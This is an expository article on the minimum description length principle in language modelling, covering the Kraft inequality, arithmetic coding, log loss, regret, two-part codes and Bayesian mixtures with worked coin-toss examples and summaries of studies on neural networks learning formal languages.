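# The Minimum Description Length Principle, Bayesian Mixtures and Minimax Prediction in Language Modelling

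## Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing the explanation of data that allows the shortest complete description of that data. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced it in a 1978 paper, *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, and it has since grown into a general theory of statistical inference. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys that theory. A reader must be able to recover the data exactly from the description, so the description has to include the explanation itself. An explanation that fits the data closely but takes many bits to state may therefore lose to a simpler one that fits less well. The principle does not require any candidate explanation to be true.

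The Minimum Description Length (MDL) principle rests on the observation that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with binary strings of 10,000 digits. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line program can print it. If it records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no description is much shorter than the string itself. A string with about four 0s for every 1, but no other pattern, can be compressed to roughly 7,220 bits. The ideal measure of compressibility would be the length of the shortest program that prints the string, called its Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can find that program for every string. Practical MDL therefore uses more restricted description methods, mainly codes built from probability distributions, such as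 the distribution a language model supplies.

### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model treats a text as a string of tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For every possible beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, take this as their formal definition of a model: one next-token distribution for each prefix, with a special end token to fill out shorter texts. The chain rule of probability then fixes the probability of every whole text:

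p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A toy model of three-token texts over the vocabulary {*a*, *b*} assigns probability 0.6 to *a* as the first token, 0.7 to *b* after *a*, and 0.5 to each token after *ab*. The probability of the text *aba* is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

The calculation also runs backwards. Anyone who has a distribution over whole texts can recover the next-token probabilities by adding up futures:

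p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(all texts that begin x₁…xₜ) / p(all texts that begin x₁…xₜ₋₁)

In the toy model, the texts that begin with ab have total probability 0.42 and those that begin with a have 0.6, so dividing recovers the probability of b after a, 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*, describes the next-step forecaster and the joint distribution as "two equivalent representations of the same object". Computing the probability of one text from the forecaster takes n steps, but computing a forecast from the joint distribution requires a sum over possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of tokens still to come. A distribution over whole texts can therefore be simple to write down but need a lot of computation to use as a next-token predictor.

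### The Kraft inequality

A binary code assigns each text a codeword made of 0s and 1s. The useful codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. With a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, a receiver can split a stream of bits into codewords without separators. If c were 01 instead, a receiver who saw a 0 would not know whether it was a or the start of c. Grünwald notes that for any code whose concatenated codewords can be read in only one way, some prefix code has the same codeword lengths, so using only prefix codes need not make codewords longer.

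Short codewords are in limited supply, and the Kraft inequality states the limit exactly. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then every prefix code satisfies

Σₓ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

The inequality follows from reading each codeword as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that begin with a given codeword of length L fill an interval of width 2^(−L). No codeword begins another, so the intervals do not overlap and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can lay intervals of the corresponding widths side by side, widest first, and read off a prefix code.

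Together the two directions tie codes to probabilities:

- *From a distribution to a code.* Let L(x) be −log₂ p(x), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up only shrinks the terms 2^(−L(x)), so their sum is at most the sum of the probabilities, which is 1. A prefix code with these lengths therefore exists.
- *From a code to a distribution.* Let q(x) = 2^(−L(x)). These numbers add up to at most 1, so they form a probability distribution, possibly with some probability left over.

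A text with probability 1/1024 thus corresponds to a codeword of ten bits, and vice versa. Codeword length is the negative base-2 logarithm of probability, so a more probable text has a shorter codeword.

The inequality also limits how many strings a code can compress. If sender and receiver fix the code in advance, it can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary strings of a given length by more than k bits. For example, a string of fair coin tosses has less than one chance in a million of shrinking by more than 20 bits. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who already knows the string can design a code that shortens it to a single 1.

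### Arithmetic coding

The Kraft inequality guarantees that a code exists, but not that a computer can produce the codeword for a long text. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents it, Shannon's original construction begins by sorting all possible messages by probability, which is infeasible for texts of a thousand tokens. Arithmetic coding, which Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, needs only the next-token probabilities at each position in the text being encoded.

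The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each token. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for language models. The example below applies it to the text aba in the toy model.

1. The first token divides [0, 1) into [0, 0.6) for a and [0.6, 1) for b. The token is a, so the encoder keeps [0, 0.6).
2. After a, the model gives a probability 0.3 and b probability 0.7. These shares divide [0, 0.6) into [0, 0.18) and [0.18, 0.6). The token is b, so the encoder keeps [0.18, 0.6).
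3. After ab the shares are equal, which gives [0.18, 0.39) and [0.39, 0.6). The token is a, so the encoder keeps [0.18, 0.39).

The last interval has width 0.21, the probability of the text, because each token multiplies the width by its own probability, as in the chain rule. The encoder then needs a short binary number in that interval. Mazor and colleagues use the midpoint and keep its first ⌈−log₂ p⌉ + 1 binary digits, where p is the probability of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Since −log₂ 0.21 is about 2.25, the codeword has 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The midpoint, 0.285, begins 0.0100 in binary, so the codeword is 0100.

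The decoder has the same model and repeats the same divisions. The codeword stands for 0.25, which lies in the part for a, then the part for b, then the part for a, so the decoder recovers the text aba.

The rule always works because a codeword of ℓ = ⌈−log₂ p⌉ + 1 bits makes 2^(−ℓ) at most p/2, which is half the width of the interval. Cutting the midpoint off after ℓ digits lowers it by less than 2^(−ℓ), so the result stays inside the interval. Adding further digits raises the result by at most 2^(−ℓ), which cannot take it past the upper end. Every number that begins with the codeword therefore lies in the interval of this one text, so no codeword can begin another. Rounding up adds less than one bit and the rule adds exactly one more, so the codeword is shorter than −log₂ p + 2 bits.

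Three bits would have been enough for aba, since the numbers that begin with 010 run from 0.25 to 0.375. The text abb is equally probable but occupies [0.39, 0.6), and no block of three binary digits fits inside that interval. The additional bit allows for intervals positioned like this one.

The two-bit overhead applies once to the whole text, not to each token. If a model gives each token in a 1,000-token text probability 0.9, each token contributes 0.152 bits, and arithmetic coding writes the text in 154 bits including the overhead. A code with a separate codeword for every token would need at least 1,000 bits, because no codeword is shorter than one bit. Finite numerical precision adds a little more, which Delétang and colleagues call negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The MDL literature ignores these overheads and treats −log₂ p(x), fractions included, as the code length. *Uncheatable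 Eval* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models as compressors, follows the same convention and divides by the size of the text in bytes so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder in practice. In principle, every prefix code corresponds to a distribution, and Delétang and colleagues estimate next-token probabilities by measuring how much each candidate token lengthens the compressed file. But file lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the estimated weights are always powers of 2. Mazor and colleagues point out that for a source with fixed probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this introduces an error at every token, and the errors add up over the text.

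A compressor that preserves alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does, can be turned into an efficient next-token predictor whose expected loss is no greater than the compressor's expected code length. No such general result is possible for compressors that scramble the order if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist. If they do, there are sources that an efficient compressor encodes perfectly on average while every efficient predictor falls short by an amount proportional to the length of the text. The equivalence between code lengths and probabilities therefore holds unconditionally, but when computing time is limited, only the conversion from predictor to compressor always works. The reverse is guaranteed only if the compressor preserves order.

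### Log loss, entropy and divergence

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. It is 0 bits for a token with probability 1, 1 bit for probability ½ and infinite for probability 0. Logarithms turn the product in the chain rule into a sum, so the losses along a text add up to its code length. For the text aba, the losses are 0.737, 0.515 and 1 bit, for a total of 2.25 bits.

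Three averages build on log loss. They assume a source p that generates the texts.

- The *entropy* of the source, H(p), is the expected value of −log₂ p(x). No uniquely decodable code has a shorter expected length, and Shannon's code comes within one bit of it.
- The *cross-entropy* of a model q relative to the source, H(p, q), is the expected value of −log₂ q(x): the average code length when the texts come from p but the code comes from q.
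- The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(p‖q), is the difference H(p, q) − H(p), the expected number of bits lost by coding with q instead of p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

If a source emits each token independently, a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3, its entropy is 0.881 bits per token. A model that gives both tokens probability ½ has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per token, so the divergence is 0.119 bits. A model that gives b probability 0 has infinite divergence, because b will eventually occur.

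Developers train language models to minimise average log loss on a large body of text, which amounts to minimising an estimate of the cross-entropy. Delétang and colleagues conclude that standard training already has maximum compression as its objective. The entropy of the source does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence between source and model by the same number of bits. Nobody knows the source of human writing, so we cannot tell from a measured loss how much of it is irreducible and how much a better model could save.

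### One distribution or a whole class

In machine learning, "model" usually means a single trained system, which for language is one distribution over texts. Statisticians often use the word for a whole family of distributions, which is called a *model class* here. A network architecture with every possible setting of its weights is a model class, and training picks out one member.

The class of all biased coins is simple enough to work through by hand. Its members differ only in the parameter θ, the probability of the token a, and each treats the tokens as independent. A text of n tokens, k of them a, has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, whatever their order. The coin with θ equal to the observed fraction k/n gives the text its highest probability, which is the best likelihood in the class.

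The running example uses two texts of ten tokens, one with seven a's (such as aabaaabaab) and one with ten. The best coin for the text with seven a's has θ = 0.7 and gives a code length of 8.813 bits. For ten a's, the best coin has θ = 1 and gives a code length of 0 bits, since it can only produce a's. A fair coin needs 10 bits for either text.

It is tempting to conclude that the class can compress these texts to 8.813 and 0 bits. It cannot, because the choice of coin depends on the text, and the receiver does not yet have the text. Texts of two tokens show what goes wrong:

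| Text | Best coin in hindsight | Best likelihood | Code length it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | θ = 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| ab | θ = ½ | ¼ | 2 bits |
| ba | θ = ½ | ¼ | 2 bits |
| bb | θ = 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

The best likelihoods add up to 2.5. Probabilities must add up to 1, so these likelihoods do not form a distribution, and by the Kraft inequality no prefix code has the corresponding lengths. For example, both aa and bb would take zero bits, so a receiver who gets an empty message could not tell which was meant. Grünwald shows that the sum exceeds 1 for every class with at least two different distributions. Either distribution alone adds up to 1, and the other gives some text a higher probability, so taking the larger value for each text pushes the sum above 1.

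### Regret, redundancy and universal distributions

Since no code can match the best member of the class on every text, the question becomes how close a code can come. The *regret* of a distribution q on a text x is the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best member in hindsight:

regret(q, x) = −log₂ q(x) − min over θ of [−log₂ p_θ(x)]

The *worst-case regret* is the largest regret over all texts of a given length. Koolen describes the same quantity using a game in which a learner announces probabilities, an opponent reveals the next token, and the learner's total loss is compared with that of the best member at the end. His lecture uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats; one nat is 1.443 bits.

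For any single coin, the regret is easy to calculate. The figures below are in bits, for texts of ten tokens.

| Coin chosen in advance | Code length, seven a's | Regret | Code length, ten a's | Regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 10.000 | 1.187 | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| θ = 0.7 | 8.813 | 0 | 5.146 | 5.146 | 17.370 |
| θ = 0.9 | 11.030 | 2.217 | 1.520 | 1.520 | 33.219 |

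A coin with θ = 0.9 does well on a text of ten a's but worse than a fair coin on one with seven a's and three b's. Its worst case is ten b's, where it uses 3.32 bits per token. The fair coin has the smallest worst-case regret of any single coin, but that regret is one bit per token however long the text is.

Regret compares q with the best fit to one particular text and needs no assumption about where the text came from. *Expected redundancy* is the expected number of extra bits q uses relative to a code built from the true source p, which is the divergence D(p‖q) over whole texts. The two measures can differ for the same predictor. If a fair coin generates the text, a fair-coin predictor has zero redundancy, and no predictor does better on average. Yet in about 12% of cases ten tosses give exactly seven a's, and the predictor then has a regret of 1.187 bits. The coin with θ = 0.7 fits that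 text better only because it was chosen after the tosses to match a chance result. When the source belongs to the class, the best member in hindsight always fits the text at least as well as the source does, so expected redundancy cannot exceed worst-case regret.

A *universal distribution* for a class is a distribution whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than the length of the text. Its extra code length per token, relative to the best-fitting member of the class, therefore shrinks towards zero, whichever member that is. Grünwald remarks that "universal" is a generous name, since the guarantee covers only the chosen class. If every coin predicts a text badly, a universal distribution for coins may also predict it badly.

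No biased coin is universal for the class of biased coins, because each has a fixed θ and loses a constant amount per token on texts with a different fraction of a's. A universal distribution has to come from outside the class, and its next-token probabilities have to change with the tokens seen so far. After nine a's in a row, for example, it should assign a higher probability to a tenth than it did to the first. The four main ways to build a universal distribution in the MDL literature are two-part codes, Bayesian mixtures, normalised maximum likelihood and prequential codes.

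## The two-part code: describe a model, then the text

Rissanen's original form of MDL was the two-part code. The sender chooses one member of the model class, transmits a description of it, and then transmits the text in the code that corresponds to that member. The receiver decodes the model, rebuilds its code and decodes the text. For a model M and a text x, the total length is

L(M) + L(x | M), where L(x | M) = −log₂ p_M(x),

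and the sender chooses the M that makes this total smallest. Sender and receiver must agree beforehand on a prefix code for the models as well as on the class.

By the Kraft inequality, the code for the models defines a prior over them, w(M) = 2^(−L(M)). Substituting it gives

L(M) + L(x | M) = −log₂ [w(M) · p_M(x)].

Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of M proportional to the product in brackets, so the model with the shortest total description has the highest posterior probability under the prior 2^(−L(M)). If the class is finite and all its members have equally long descriptions, this is the model that fits best. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point out that for a given network architecture, any prior over the weights yields a valid two-part code, and different priors give the network different description lengths.

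Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed two-part messages in 1968, ten years before Rissanen. In their approach, minimum message length, the prior represents belief, and the best code is the one with the shortest expected message under that prior. MDL uses a prior only to build a code, so the prior doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

If models are described in a general-purpose programming language, L(M) is the length of the shortest program that computes M, known as the Kolmogorov complexity of M. Shaw and colleagues show that such a two-part code matches or beats every other on every dataset, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. But no algorithm can find the minimum code length, and on a short text the constant can outweigh everything else.

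### How precisely to state a parameter

A biased coin's θ can be any number between 0 and 1, but the sender can transmit only finitely many digits. For texts of ten tokens, an obvious solution is the grid 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, which contains every fraction of a's that can occur. Specifying one of the eleven points takes log₂ 11 = 3.459 bits. The text with seven a's then takes 3.459 + 8.813 = 12.272 bits, and the text with ten a's takes 3.459 + 0 = 3.459 bits. The first total exceeds the 10 bits needed with the fair coin, because describing θ takes more bits than it saves on that text.

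Eleven points turn out to be too many for so short a text. Suppose the grid has spacing δ near the best parameter θ̂ = k/n. Halving δ adds one bit to the description, so the parameter costs about log₂(1/δ) bits. Rounding θ̂ to a grid point θ lengthens the code for the text by n · D(θ̂‖θ) bits, which for small errors is close to n(θ − θ̂)² / (2 ln 2 · θ̂(1 − θ̂)). The squared rounding error averages δ²/12. The two costs together are

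log₂(1/δ) + nδ² / (24 ln 2 · θ̂(1 − θ̂)),

and the sum is smallest at δ = √(12 θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n). With that spacing, the parameter costs ½ log₂ n bits plus a term that does not grow with n, and rounding costs another 0.72 bits on average, however long the text.

The factor of one half comes from the square root. Chance variation in the observed fraction of a's also shrinks as 1/√n, so further digits would mostly record noise. For 1,000 tokens, ½ log₂ n is about 5 bits, whereas specifying one of all 1,001 possible fractions takes almost 10. By the same argument, a smooth class with d parameters needs about (d/2) log₂ n bits. That grows far more slowly than n, so the two-part code is universal for the class.

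At ten tokens, a grid of only four coins, with θ = 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, improves on the eleven-point grid for both texts:

| Code | Seven a's | Ten a's | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| Eleven coins | 12.272 | 3.459 | 3.459 |
| Four coins | 10.894 | 2.740 | 2.782 |

### Learning words and grammars

Two doctoral theses from 1996 used the same trade-off to learn linguistic structure from raw text. Chen's *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* induced probabilistic grammars by starting with a very simple grammar and adding rules whenever they shortened the total description. A rule that joins two symbols into a larger unit takes log₂ s bits for each of them, where s is the number of symbols in the grammar. With 1,024 symbols, the rule is therefore worth adding only if it saves more than about 20 bits in the text. Chen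 reports better performance than earlier algorithms for grammar induction.

De Marcken (1996), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, learned a lexicon from text without spaces. His program alternated between re-estimating the probabilities of its words and adding or deleting words to shorten the description. It built each long word from shorter ones, so *watermelon*, at first an accidental string of fragments, could later become *water* plus *melon*. On Chinese text, the resulting structure matched 97% of true word boundaries and violated fewer than 1.3%.

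De Marcken also pointed out a limit of the method, which is that a learner looking for short descriptions may store a phrase as one word even when the phrase is common for reasons unrelated to the language. For example, a child hears *eat your peas* more often than *eat your plate* because people eat peas and don't eat plates. Storing the phrase does less harm if long entries are built out of shorter ones, because the entry still contains *eat*, *your* and *peas*.

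### Networks that count almost correctly

Formal languages allow a stricter test because the true distribution is known. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights of a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, by hand so that it counts correctly for every n. They then trained networks of the same architecture in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalties on the weights, the amount of data and the stopping rule.

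The trained network with the lowest validation loss had trained on strings up to n = 21 and been validated on strings up to n = 71. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable tokens right, and from n = 73 on, it accepted strings with one b too few. Its log loss on the training text was practically the same as the exact network's, so likelihood barely distinguished the two. The MDL score favoured the exact network, at about 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the best network in the neighbourhood of the trained one. Almost all of the difference came from the description of the weights.

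Lan and colleagues looked only at a two-dimensional slice of weight space around each network, so a shorter but inexact network could exist elsewhere. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, searched more widely. Their six languages included nested brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) and of two kinds (Dyck-2), and a fragment of English with relative clauses. For each language they placed an exact network in a population of random ones, and a genetic algorithm mutated and selected networks for up to 25,000 generations. They compared the MDL objective with likelihood plus an L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values), likelihood plus an L2 penalty (the sum of their squares), and likelihood alone with a cap on network size. Each gap below is how far the selected network's test code length lay above the optimum.

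| Language | Exact network, bits | MDL's choice, bits | Gap, MDL | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
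| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The MDL search did not always keep the exact solution. On Dyck-2 it replaced the exact network with one that was 252 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits for the training text, which was the right choice by the MDL criterion. If the loss per string stayed the same, the exact network would need nearly thirty times as much text to give the shorter total code length. On toy English the selected network gave probability zero to a token that can occur, which makes the code length infinite. The gap in the table is finite only because Abudy and colleagues replaced zeros with a tiny probability.

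Every search in the experiment began with the answer in its population, so the results show which solutions each objective retains, but not which ones a learner would discover. The MDL objective is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Shaw and colleagues built a differentiable variant of the two-part code for Transformers, which measures the bits needed to describe a distribution over weights instead of a single setting. They tested it on deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Weights set by hand had a code length of about 870 bits and gave correct answers on all strings longer than those in training. The objective favoured this exact solution, but training from random weights never came near it. That training ended at 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy on longer strings, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training.

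Gradient descent can find exact solutions without a description-length term if the training data contain more than finished strings. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid. The training examples recorded every step of a calculation, but not the internal states behind the steps, and the loss was squared error. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, controllers correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete programs from the trained networks and proved them equivalent to the schoolbook algorithm. The failures on aⁿbⁿ therefore show that likelihood on finished strings can be nearly equal for an exact and an inexact network, but not that exact learning requires an MDL objective.

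### The length depends on the code

All of these results depend on how the researchers chose to encode a model. Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, so 2/5 takes 13 bits and a fraction with a large numerator and denominator takes many more. If they had used 32 bits for every weight, the usual size of a floating-point number, the exact LSTM and the trained one would have had the same length, because they have the same number of weights, and the comparison would again have depended only on likelihood. Storing θ in 32 bits would also raise the total code length for the text with seven a's to 40.8 bits, and storing it in 16 bits would lower the total to 24.8. The coin would be practically the same in both cases, so the measured complexity would depend on the storage format.

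A poor code can also lead a learner to reject real structure. De Marcken criticised other work on grammar learning for estimating description lengths by crude symbol counts, which assign too many bits to parameters. In one such system, accepting parameters that appeared to lengthen the total description improved generalisation.

The case against L1 and L2 penalties also depends on how the weights are encoded. Abudy and colleagues argue that a numerically small weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits, but this is possible only if precision is unlimited. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that for looped Transformers with fixed-precision weights, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function, suitably scaled, approaches K / log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. At fixed precision, then, a penalty on the norm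 approximately penalizes description length. The theorem concerns the best possible network for increasingly complex functions, so it is compatible with the poor results of L1 and L2 on small networks.

Changing the description language need not make predictions on new data from the same source much worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a second language lengthens every description by at most a constant factor, the description-length term in the usual error bound grows by no more than that factor. But the shortest rule in one language may not be the shortest in the other, and two rules that agree on all the training data can disagree on other inputs. Trained networks have no standard description language. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that earlier bounds linking description length to generalisation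 do not settle how to measure the description length of a network.

### Wasted codewords

Even with a sensible code for the models, a two-part code is longer than necessary because it gives each text several codewords and the sender uses only the shortest. Under the eleven-point grid, the text aabaaabaab has nine codewords, one for each coin from 0.1 to 0.9. The shortest codewords for all 1,024 texts of ten tokens use only 0.424 of the total of 1 that the Kraft inequality allows.

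*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) mentions a way to recover the loss. Once the receiver knows which model the sender chose, only texts for which that model is the best choice remain possible. A receiver who decodes θ = 0.7 knows that the text has exactly seven a's. There are 120 such texts, so log₂ 120 = 6.907 bits are enough to identify one, and the total falls from 12.272 to 10.366 bits. The counting is easy for coins, but nobody can list the texts that would have led to a given setting of a neural network's weights.

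### Predicting with the single best model

Poland and Hutter's main result bounds prediction error when a countable class of models contains the true source, which has prior weight w. For a Bayesian mixture, the expected squared errors of the next-token probabilities, summed over an infinite text, total at most ln(1/w). For predictors based on the best two-part description, the corresponding bound is of order 1/w. This is exponentially larger, since 1/w equals 2^L for a source with an L-bit description. For a 20-bit source, the mixture's bound is about 14 and the two-part bound is of the order of a million.

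One of their examples shows that the gap can be real. Take 1,000 deterministic sources with equal weights. One of them, the true source, produces 1s forever. Each of the others switches permanently from 1s to 0s at a different position, the first immediately and the last after 998 tokens. To predict the next token, the two-part predictor finds the shortest description of the text followed by 1 and of the text followed by 0. Until the last possible switch, each continuation fits some source perfectly, and all sources have equally long descriptions, so the predictor gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each. It therefore loses one bit on each of the first 999 tokens.

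The probability the mixture gives each continuation also depends on how many sources predict it. At the start only one source in a thousand predicts a 0, and the mixture's total loss is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The two-part code for the whole text is equally short. Its code lengths work well for transmitting a finished text, but they do not obey the chain rule, and rescaling them into next-token probabilities at every step causes the additional loss.

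In machine learning it is more common to use the text so far to select one model and then predict with it alone, as when a developer trains a network with a penalty on its weights and then deploys it. The log loss of this method can be infinite. Suppose the class has two equally weighted coins, a fair one and one that always gives *a*, and the source is the fair coin. If the first token is *a*, the always-*a* coin has the shorter total description and is selected. It gives *b* probability zero, so the log loss is infinite if the next token is *b*, which happens half the time.

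These are worst cases, and both kinds of two-part prediction still converge to the true probabilities with probability one when the source is in the class. Poland and Hutter find that the exponential bound is sharp for a class of biased coins, but the error falls in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. Other researchers had already proved that the error falls rapidly for independent tokens if the prior weights decrease quickly enough. The deterministic example shows that no such guarantee holds for sources in general without further assumptions.

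## Bayesian mixtures: average over models instead of choosing one

With a two-part code, the sender picks one member of the class and leaves the text's other codewords unused. A Bayesian mixture uses every member at once. Each member θ gets a weight w(θ), the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a text x is the weighted average

p_w(x) = Σ_θ w(θ) · p_θ(x).

The weights are the prior. For a continuous parameter, such as the bias of a coin, w is a density and an integral replaces the sum. The probabilities that each member gives to the texts of a given length add up to 1, so their average does too, and the mixture's ideal code lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality. The mixture is usually not a member of the class. For example, when we average over coins with different biases, no single coin gives the same probabilities to sequences of flips.

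### From whole texts to the next token

Let y be the text so far and z a possible next token. The next-token probability is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one:

p_w(z | y) = p_w(yz) / p_w(y) = Σ_θ w(θ) · p_θ(yz) / p_w(y).

By the chain rule, p_θ(yz) = p_θ(y) · p_θ(z | y). Substituting this and collecting the factors that do not involve z gives

p_w(z | y) = Σ_θ w(θ | y) · p_θ(z | y), where w(θ | y) = w(θ) · p_θ(y) / p_w(y).

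The new weights w(θ | y) are the posterior given by Bayes' rule. The mixture's prediction is therefore an average of its members' predictions, weighted in proportion to each member's prior weight times the probability it gave to the text so far. Koolen obtains the same formula from the theory of prediction with expert advice, where it is a special case of the Aggregating Algorithm. That theory treats the members only as forecasters with a record of past predictions.

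The previous section used two equally weighted coins, a fair one and one that always gives *a*. After a first *a*, selecting the better coin gave *b* probability zero and risked an infinite loss. The mixture gives the fair coin a posterior weight of 1/3 and the other coin 2/3, so *b* still has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If *b* follows, the mixture's total loss on the two tokens is 0.415 + 2.585 = 3 bits, exactly one more than with the fair coin alone.

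### A regret bound for every text

That one bit is an instance of a general bound. All terms in the sum that defines p_w(x) are non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

p_w(x) ≥ w(θ) · p_θ(x).

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log₂ p_w(x) ≤ −log₂ p_θ(x) + log₂(1/w(θ)).

The mixture's regret against any member is therefore at most log₂(1/w(θ)) bits. The proof uses no assumption about how the text arose, so the bound holds even if an opponent chose the text to increase the mixture's regret. It also holds at every point in the text. For a class of M equally weighted members, the bound is log₂ M bits for a text of any length, which accounts for the 10 bits that the mixture of 1,000 deterministic sources lost in the previous section. In a countably infinite class the weights cannot all be equal, but the bound for each member still does not depend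 on the length of the text.

The same inequality implies that a mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights. The two-part code length is −log₂ of the largest term w(θ) · p_θ(x), while the mixture's is −log₂ of the sum of all the terms. Grünwald notes that the mixture code is strictly shorter whenever more than one member gives the text a positive probability. The difference is exactly −log₂ of the posterior weight of the member that the two-part code selects, so the two codes are almost equally long when that member has nearly all of that weight. With the eleven-coin grid, the mixture encodes the text with seven *a*'s in 10.502 bits instead of 12.272, because the coin with θ = 0.7 has only 29% of the posterior weight. For ten *a*'s the difference is smaller, 2.883 bits instead of 3.459, because the always-*a* coin has 67%.

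For the class of all coins, any single θ has zero weight, which makes the bound useless, so we apply it to a neighbourhood of coins instead. Coins within about 1/√n of the best one need only a constant number of extra bits on n tokens, by the same calculation that set the grid spacing for the two-part code. A smooth prior gives that neighbourhood a weight proportional to 1/√n, so the regret is about ½ log₂ n plus a constant, provided the best θ is not too close to 0 or 1.

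### The Laplace and Krichevsky-Trofimov rules

Two priors for the biased coin lead to prediction rules simple enough to apply by hand. The uniform prior treats all values of θ alike. Integrating the probability of a text with n₁ *a*'s among n tokens gives

∫₀¹ θ^(n₁) (1 − θ)^(n − n₁) dθ = n₁! (n − n₁)! / (n + 1)!

The probability that the next token is *a* is the value for a text with one more *a* divided by this value, which simplifies to (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). This is the Laplace rule, and it equals the fraction of tokens that are *a* after adding one extra *a* and one extra *b* to the text.

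The Jeffreys prior has density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which puts more weight on values of θ near 0 and 1. With this prior, the same calculation gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, (n₁ + ½)/(n + 1), which starts each count at one half instead of one. After nine *a*'s in a row, the probability of a tenth is 0.909 under the Laplace rule and 0.95 under the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. The table shows the predictions of both rules on *aabaaabaab*.

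| Token | Laplace probability | Loss, bits | Krichevsky-Trofimov probability | Loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| a | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| b | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.167 | 2.585 |
| a | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.678 |
| a | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| a | 0.714 | 0.485 | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| b | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.214 | 2.222 |
| a | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.688 | 0.541 |
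| a | 0.700 | 0.515 | 0.722 | 0.469 |
| b | 0.273 | 1.874 | 0.250 | 2.000 |
| Total | | 10.366 | | 10.840 |

The order of the tokens changes the individual losses but not their total. Every text with seven *a*'s and three *b*'s takes 10.366 bits under the Laplace rule, the same as under the two-part code after the sender has removed its waste. The two agree because a uniform prior makes all eleven counts of *a* equally probable, and all orderings within each count are equally probable.

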